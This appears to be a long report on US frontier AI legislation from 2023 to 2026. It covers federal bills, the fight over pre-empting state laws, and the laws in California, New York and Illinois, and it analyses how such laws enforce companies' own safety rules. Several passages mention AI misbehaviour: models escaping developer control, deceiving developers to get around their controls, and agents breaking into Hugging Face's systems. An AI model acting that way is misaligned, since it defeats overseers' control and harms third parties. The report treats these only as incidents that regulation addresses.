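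### Licensing and reporting, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. It would have required companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and let that body audit applicants. It would also have let victims of AI harms sue. Licensing can meet all four conditions, because an outside body sets the terms, inspects the company and can take away its right to operate. But the senators left the thresholds and penalties to a later bill, and neither chamber voted on a licensing scheme.

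Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted to pass a bipartisan AI law within a year (AP, *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum*). He held nine private forums with technology executives and other guests, which led to a May 2024 roadmap recommending at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI (IBTimes UK, *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*, 2026). Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the forums' secrecy for the lack of a law, because the press and the public learned little about the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Secrecy is probably not the main explanation, since Senators Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings and didn't get a law passed either.

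President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training a model above a computing threshold to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and what their red-team tests had found. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Like other disclosure duties, the requirement left developers to decide whether to release a model, and the order set no penalty of its own.

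Developers could not change President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it without needing Congress on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers to file quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

### The campaign against state laws

Republican leaders then tried to stop the states from regulating AI before Congress had agreed on a federal replacement. Senator Ted Cruz led a push to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, and the House passed a version in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn forced a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).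 Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the measure was clearly going to lose. The vote left state laws enforceable but placed no duty on any developer.

Supporters tried again that autumn to add the ban on state AI laws to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. They dropped the ban in December. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

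On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targeted state AI laws and put no safety duty on developers. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department was to list those laws, as Lennett (2026) notes in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

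In the main lawsuits, xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law. Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have hastened the change, but they did not settle whether the administration's legal theory was sound. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president generally needs authority from Congress to make such law.

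In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a national standard to displace state laws that "impose undue burdens". It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, objected that the framework would remove the state rules on frontier AI and replace them with "essentially nothing". The framework had no transparency requirements and mentioned severe risks only as a matter of national security.

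### A voluntary order and a bipartisan draft, June 2026

At the start of June, Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asked some companies to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The reviews were voluntary, but even OpenAI called for compulsory federal testing in the plan it published that week.

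On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and disclose their risk assessments before each release. Licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would have checked every six months whether each developer was following its framework. The draft set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and it gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a legal foundation and $300 million over three years.

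This greatly improved on the voluntary order in detection and penalties. But developers would still have written their own frameworks, and the auditors would have checked compliance with those frameworks. The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models, though not their use, for the same three years. That provision caused most of the opposition. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove it. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act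 of 2026*. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but recommended against passing it. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The draft also faced a procedural obstacle. As one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. In July, the Science Committee approved the parts on research and education that it had received, but these had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

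### The FRONTIER Act

The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. Besides creating a power to issue emergency orders, the bill would give developers continuing duties that increase with their size. Large developers would have to write and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

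A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not rewrite its framework to fall below them. The company could still change its rules above that minimum, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any major change.

The House bill sets a loose test for adequate safeguards. They are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $200 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes. The verifier would first have to accept the estimate of benefits, but such estimates are very uncertain.

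Enforcement might also lack money and staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill has neither. The new Under Secretary would have to license verifiers and write detailed rules within 180 days. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that employees would have no way to report violations of the law.

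Even so, this bill comes closer than the June draft to meeting the four conditions, particularly when a danger is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to a press release on Capitol Releases, though he still saw flaws. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. Narrower preemption won over some critics, but these endorsements don't show that the bill had a majority.

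The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might get a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

### Competing bills in the summer and autumn

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain the ability to slow or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Such a rule would help in an emergency but would do little to show officials that one is developing. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working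 on a bill to require developers to test models with government experts. Cruz said he hoped it would gain traction, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill based on its June framework, and Politico published it in October. According to law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

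*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The FRONTIER Act also makes Commerce the only federal body that could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. But under that Act the Commerce Secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval before any restriction takes effect. Requiring approval first would better protect a company against political abuse, but it would take longer in an emergency.

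On 30 November Amodei published a more demanding outline. He again called for government power to block unsafe models, and added risk assessments before training and evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

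### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and from January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That figure combines two issues, so it may include voters who were angry about electricity bills but had no view on catastrophic risk.

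On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one (floor preemption). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for systems that help build their successors. These changes would improve coverage and detection, but they removed most of what the original bill had offered to people who wanted a single national rule.

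The same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline meets none of the four conditions until it becomes a statute.

Democrats also disagreed about who should write the law. Senator Ben Ray Luján had asked in September for a select committee on AI to coordinate work now spread across many committees. He argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Senator John Hickenlooper took up the idea in November and pressed both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to commit to a plan. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer, preferred a joint House-Senate committee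 and promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days.

Some committee leaders opposed a select committee. Cruz said taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming House chairs lobbied against a new panel to protect their jurisdictions. A select committee could reduce the delay of sending one bill to eight committees, but Luján's version would only develop recommendations, so the existing committees would still have to approve the bills. Schumer won re-election as leader on 1 December without saying whether he supported a select committee.

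On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no consensus on preemption, a new committee or a bill's core provisions. Developers were covered only by the voluntary White House accord of September. The unpassed bills expire when Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### One national rule or stronger state laws

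One argument for a single national rule is that a developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state, so each additional state law can impose costs on the same training run. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Federal agencies have classified knowledge of weapons that state attorneys general lack. A federal order could also stop a release nationwide, which no state can clearly do. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could implement transparency and audit rules better, while state attorneys general would still help enforce them.

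Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has not produced a replacement. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States can correct a weak law sooner than Congress can. The June draft borrowed from frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, so preemption would stop the kind of experiments that made the federal draft possible. If Congress displaced state law but failed to fund the new federal office, developers might face weaker enforcement than before.

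The successive proposals would have displaced less and less state law:

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that "impose undue burdens", including on AI development | None specific to frontier risks |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, disclosure and audits |
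| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting | Frameworks, audits, verification and emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only those weaker than the federal law | The same, with added rules on AI that helps build AI |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets of the July bill's "new substantive obligations" clause, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. Laws on privacy, consumer protection and children would mostly remain in force under the bill.

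Floor preemption answers the main objection from the states, but it requires deciding which law is stronger. Suppose a state requires two audits a year with a maximum fine of $1 million, and federal law requires one audit with fines of $1 million a day. Neither law is clearly stronger, because the state law is better at detecting breaches and the federal law is better at deterring them. A court might have to compare them clause by clause. Developers could also still face different additional duties in each state.

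Replacing state laws with a uniform federal rule is worthwhile if the rule meets the four conditions better than they do and an agency is able to enforce it. The 2025 moratorium clearly failed that test. The July FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing it because the Act's emergency orders go beyond anything in a disclosure law, but its new office lacks funding, which is a serious weakness.

### No law passed, or no law possible

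No frontier safety bill has had a floor vote in Congress, so the failures so far do not prove that Congress would reject binding rules. In September Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he had not "seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet". Congress has passed narrower AI legislation, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

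But preemption has made agreement difficult because both sides can prefer waiting to compromising. Supporters of state laws keep those laws while Congress does nothing. People who want a national rule may fear that a bill without broad preemption would add federal duties to their state ones. The elections strengthened the Democrats' bargaining position, which makes a stricter bill more likely to pass the House but gives Republicans less reason to sponsor it.

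A strong AI law is possible in the new Congress but not assured. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so if all 56 Democrats agree they need four Republicans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even with every Democrat in favour, 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin expects that to be difficult unless the sponsors weaken the bill until it is not especially useful.

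Trump has repeatedly resisted regulation, but he might not veto every measure. He has said he favours kill switches, and Cruz wants the parties to find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Supporters could also attach a provision to a bill the president needs, as leaders of both parties were trying to do with chip export controls in the defence bill at the end of 2026. A duty to report incidents seems much easier to pass this way than a power to block releases, but developers would still decide whether to release a model. The president cannot veto state laws, and in November Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

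## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York, Illinois and elsewhere

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws. California's and New York's laws are weaker than the bills their legislatures originally passed. California's governor vetoed the state's first bill, and New York's governor signed the bill there only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it.

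### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed at the end of August, would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would also have covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so it could have applied to a laboratory with no customers. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

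Before training began, a developer needed protection against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's own control. A company that published its model's weights could have complied without being able to recall copies others had downloaded. Cloud companies also had to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running a covered model.

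The bill's central rule would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not have used such a model internally either, except to train it, test it or comply with the law. They would have made the first judgement about the risk themselves, without needing an official's approval. But from 2026 an independent auditor with access to unredacted records would have checked their compliance every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement to the state's attorney general.

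The attorney general could sue for damages and ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model whose computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one. A developer could not pass this liability on to customers by contract.

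A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, whether the developer's safety protocol was worse than those of comparable developers. This would have given each company a reason to keep up with careful rivals, but it would also have made a lax company look better if the whole industry became lax.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, called it a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The companies had committed to testing and safety protocols, but not to paying damages or submitting to annual audits. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom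 vetoes bill SB 1047*. Opponents included OpenAI (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*) and the state's chamber of commerce, which argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024).

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and gave three main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a system, so it applied strict standards to basic functions as well as to critical decisions and sensitive data. Finally, he said the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

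Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

Newsom's first objection has some merit, since OpenAI's o1-mini is small but capable. His second fits a law about hiring software better than one about weapons, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know which user will try to build a weapon with it. The law he signed a year later has the same 10^26 threshold and also ignores how people use a model, so either he had changed his mind about the objections or they had not been decisive.

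### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Cuéllar had proposed the national registry with Hadfield. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. It argued that companies should have to disclose their own research on risks, citing the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. Wiener used the group's recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

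The law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) keeps the published safety document, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the Board of Frontier Models and the duties on cloud companies. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, but the text doesn't mention damages or an order to stop a violation.

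SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Ordinary disclosure rules would miss this risk, because a company might use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

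Legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably as they amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that they made the internal risk assessments confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also ended the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, but the legislature can ignore them.

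SB 53 also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's servers, causing $5 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had 72 hours to report this if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly this kind of incident. Lehane has since written that developers should have to notify an organization promptly when their models get past its security and reach its protected systems.

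SB 53's whistleblower rules partly meet the demands of employees' 2024 "right to warn" letter. They protect an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But they cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if those staff report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer outside the safety team or an employee who talks to a newspaper would have to rely on other laws.

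### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In support of his bill, Gounardes (2025) asked in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The bill would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

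Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original text with language close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

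Hochul's complaint about specificity was fair, because a developer has to guess what a court will later consider an "unreasonable risk." But the amendments removed the ban instead of making it more specific. Gounardes compared the amended law to one that requires a carmaker to publish and follow a seatbelt policy but does not specify how strong a seatbelt has to be.

New York's law is still stronger than California's in several ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. A developer can set its own schedule for reporting on internal risks only if a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. The department can also write rules. Large developers pay for the office's work, which should protect the office from the funding shortage that threatens its federal counterpart in the FRONTIER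 Act.

A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must name the company, its main owners and its contacts, and include anything else the office asks for. The company must renew it at least every two years. This resembles Hadfield's registry, except that the information New York lists is about the company rather than its models.

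### Audits in Illinois and verifiers elsewhere

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028. California had dropped this requirement, and its officials mostly have to take a developer's published claims on trust. The wait until 2028 is long, given that OpenAI and Anthropic each released several models in 2026 alone. Legislators may have wanted to give a profession of AI auditors time to develop.

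Two California bills from September 2026 deal with who those auditors should be. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence, according to Lehane. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organizations qualified to assess AI risks. Lehane preferred that any requirement to use such assessors come from Congress.

Accounts of SB 813 conflict. Lehane wrote on 9 September that the legislature had passed both bills and that they were on their way to Newsom, whose signature they still needed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says SB 813 failed in that session, and describes a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private organization's standards. Perhaps the accounts differ because the legislature rejected that protection and passed a narrower bill, but this is a guess.

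In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot programme that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations. Certification by one of them would give a company partial protection in court. Virginia has told a state commission to study the same idea, and Massachusetts legislators are considering a frontier safety bill with independent audits.

The Institute for Law & AI objects to how most of these schemes pay for verification. Developers usually choose and pay the organization that certifies them, so a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to check carefully. The insurer would be a private outsider able to penalize the developer, though a law would still have to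 require the developer to buy the policy.

Even with better verifiers, Connecticut's certification would also be limited by how much a certificate is worth to the developer. If a certificate saves a developer $20 million in expected legal costs, but the verifier asks for a month's delay that would cost $270 million, the developer will do without the certificate.

### The laws compared

The table compares SB 1047 with the two statutes most like it.

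| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Effective date | None; audits would have begun in 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety document | Protocol that meets a standard of reasonable care | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, described "in detail" |
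| Condition for release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report | A published report and a disclosure statement on file |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services |
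| Enforcing office | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |

SB 1047 would have come closest to meeting the four conditions for a binding rule. The bill covered the dangerous conduct itself, including risky internal use. Auditors and the attorney general could see unredacted records. Fines rose with the cost of the model, and a court could order a developer to stop. The developer wrote its own protocol but could not waive the legal standard behind it. The bill's weakest point was the term "unreasonable risk", which a court might not have interpreted until after an accident.

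Like other disclosure laws, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information, but its fines are too small to constrain their decisions about releasing models. Developers must keep unredacted copies of what they publish for five years, but the attorney general has no right under the law to see them on request, as SB 1047 would have allowed. A developer can also change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

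The amended RAISE Act does better on detection because it requires faster reports and has a dedicated office. It may also do slightly better on the fourth condition if the department uses its rulemaking power to require more than companies would do voluntarily. It shares California's weakness on penalties for breaches. Illinois's audits improve detection from 2028, but an auditor's finding that a safeguard is weak does not by itself penalize the developer for leaving it weak. Connecticut's pilot fails the conditions because developers can decline to seek certification.

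None of these state laws requires an official to approve a model before release. SB 1047 would not have required approval either, but it would have let a court block a release. New York's filing requirement comes closest because it is illegal to operate without filing, but a company only has to submit paperwork to comply. California and New York also do not set a level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model.

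The timing of the disclosures widens this gap. In both states a developer may publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release. An official could therefore first read about a serious risk on the day the model is released, and SB 53 would give her no power to suspend it.

### Why companies came to support state laws

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. By September 2026 it had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the independent audits being considered in Massachusetts, and that month it endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405. Anthropic supported such legislation earlier. When SB 53 neared its final votes in September 2025, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly committee's analysis named among the bill's supporters.

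One explanation is that the laws became weaker. OpenAI opposed a bill that banned risky releases and later supported laws without such a ban. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice, so much of the law required them to do what they already did. They had little to lose by supporting it, and it would require less open rivals to adopt the same practices.

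The other explanation is that the risks became clearer. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". By then OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had rated a model Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's support for audits fits this explanation better than the first, because Illinois's law requires more of developers than California's.

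OpenAI also had a strategic reason. Lehane hopes for what he calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards until they amount to a national baseline that Congress can write into law. A company that expects this has an interest in helping to shape the early state laws. If states "converge", as he wants, OpenAI would also be spared from following many different rules.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's release ban, audits and damages, which probably explains most of the change in OpenAI's position between the two bills. That cannot explain why OpenAI then backed laws with audits, and OpenAI's stated reason is more believable there. Still, its June 2026 federal plan left release decisions to the developer, as does every state law it has supported in California and New York. Its response to a bill with SB 1047's release ban would be a better test of how far its position has moved.

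Trade associations changed their positions less. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The associations' members include many companies that don't build frontier models and may fear that legislators will later expand a narrow law to cover them.

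## Laws that enforce a company's own safety rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave developers to write their own safety rules. According to Morrison Foerster's (2025) summary, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law's penalty section allows a fine when a developer fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law). OpenAI could therefore face a state lawsuit in 2026 for breaking a promise that it could have broken in 2025 with only some bad press.

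Williams and Freund note that developers' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Law and self-governance therefore overlap, because the state can enforce a rule that a company wrote. How well such a rule binds the company depends on how much control the company keeps over it.

### Management-based regulation and enforced self-regulation

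In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared three ways of regulating a risky business. Government can prescribe a technology, such as a particular chimney filter. It can set a performance limit, such as an emissions cap. Or it can require the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. They called this third approach management-based regulation. In food safety, one of their cases, a processor has to find the points where contamination could enter, set limits for each, and keep records that inspectors can read.

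They concluded that this approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one instruction to fit them all and where officials cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI meets the second condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want regulators to focus on developers' procedures, point out that nobody agrees on how to measure dangerous properties such as a tendency to deceive. These properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Frontier AI fits the first condition less well, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier and these firms build similar products. But the firms' methods change so quickly that an instruction written for all of them might not suit any of them a year later.

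Coglianese and Lazer also warned that "good management" is an ambiguous standard, so officials have to be involved at several stages. An official who only receives a plan may not be able to tell whether it is thorough or just for show.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforced self-regulation, in which each company proposes its own rules and a public agency approves them or sends them back. A company that then breaks an approved rule is breaking the law. They thought the method best suited large companies, which could afford an internal compliance unit with some independence. They also wanted public-interest groups to watch the agency in case it grew too close to the industry.

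SB 53 omits several of their steps:

| Step | Enforced self-regulation | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The company | The company |
| Approving them | A public agency, which can impose harsher standard rules if the company's are inadequate | Nobody |
| Watching for breaches | An internal unit that must tell the agency if management overrules it | The company, with legal protection for some whistleblowers |
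| Punishing a breach | The state | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing the rules | The agency must approve the change | The company publishes the change and its reasons |

Few officials in 2025 could have judged a developer's safety framework, and an official who approved a bad one would have given it the state's authority. That is a better reason for not requiring approval than the expense. Approving every company's rules would be very expensive in an industry with thousands of factories, but with five to ten developers, an agency could read each framework closely.

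### What the company can still change

Under SB 53, a developer must follow its own safety framework but can change it by announcing the change. Suppose the framework promises four weeks of cybersecurity tests before each release. If the developer tests for only two weeks, it breaks the law, even if its chief executive approved the shortcut. But if it first amends the framework to promise two weeks, the same release is legal. The weak step is therefore amendment, which falls under the fourth condition for a binding rule.

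The 30-day deadline for publishing a change further weakens this step. Read literally, it lets a developer shorten its tests on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new text on 30 March. For those four weeks, outsiders would be comparing the release with a promise the company had already withdrawn. A court might refuse to accept an unpublished amendment as a defence, but none has ruled on this.

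Requiring a company to announce changes still matters because its critics and employees can respond. Had SB 53 applied in 2025, Google DeepMind would have had to publish a reason for any material change it made to its framework that year.

A company can also write a rule so loosely that nothing breaks it. xAI's clause on what it "may" show outside experts is an example. Enforcing such a rule adds little, even with large fines.

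### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

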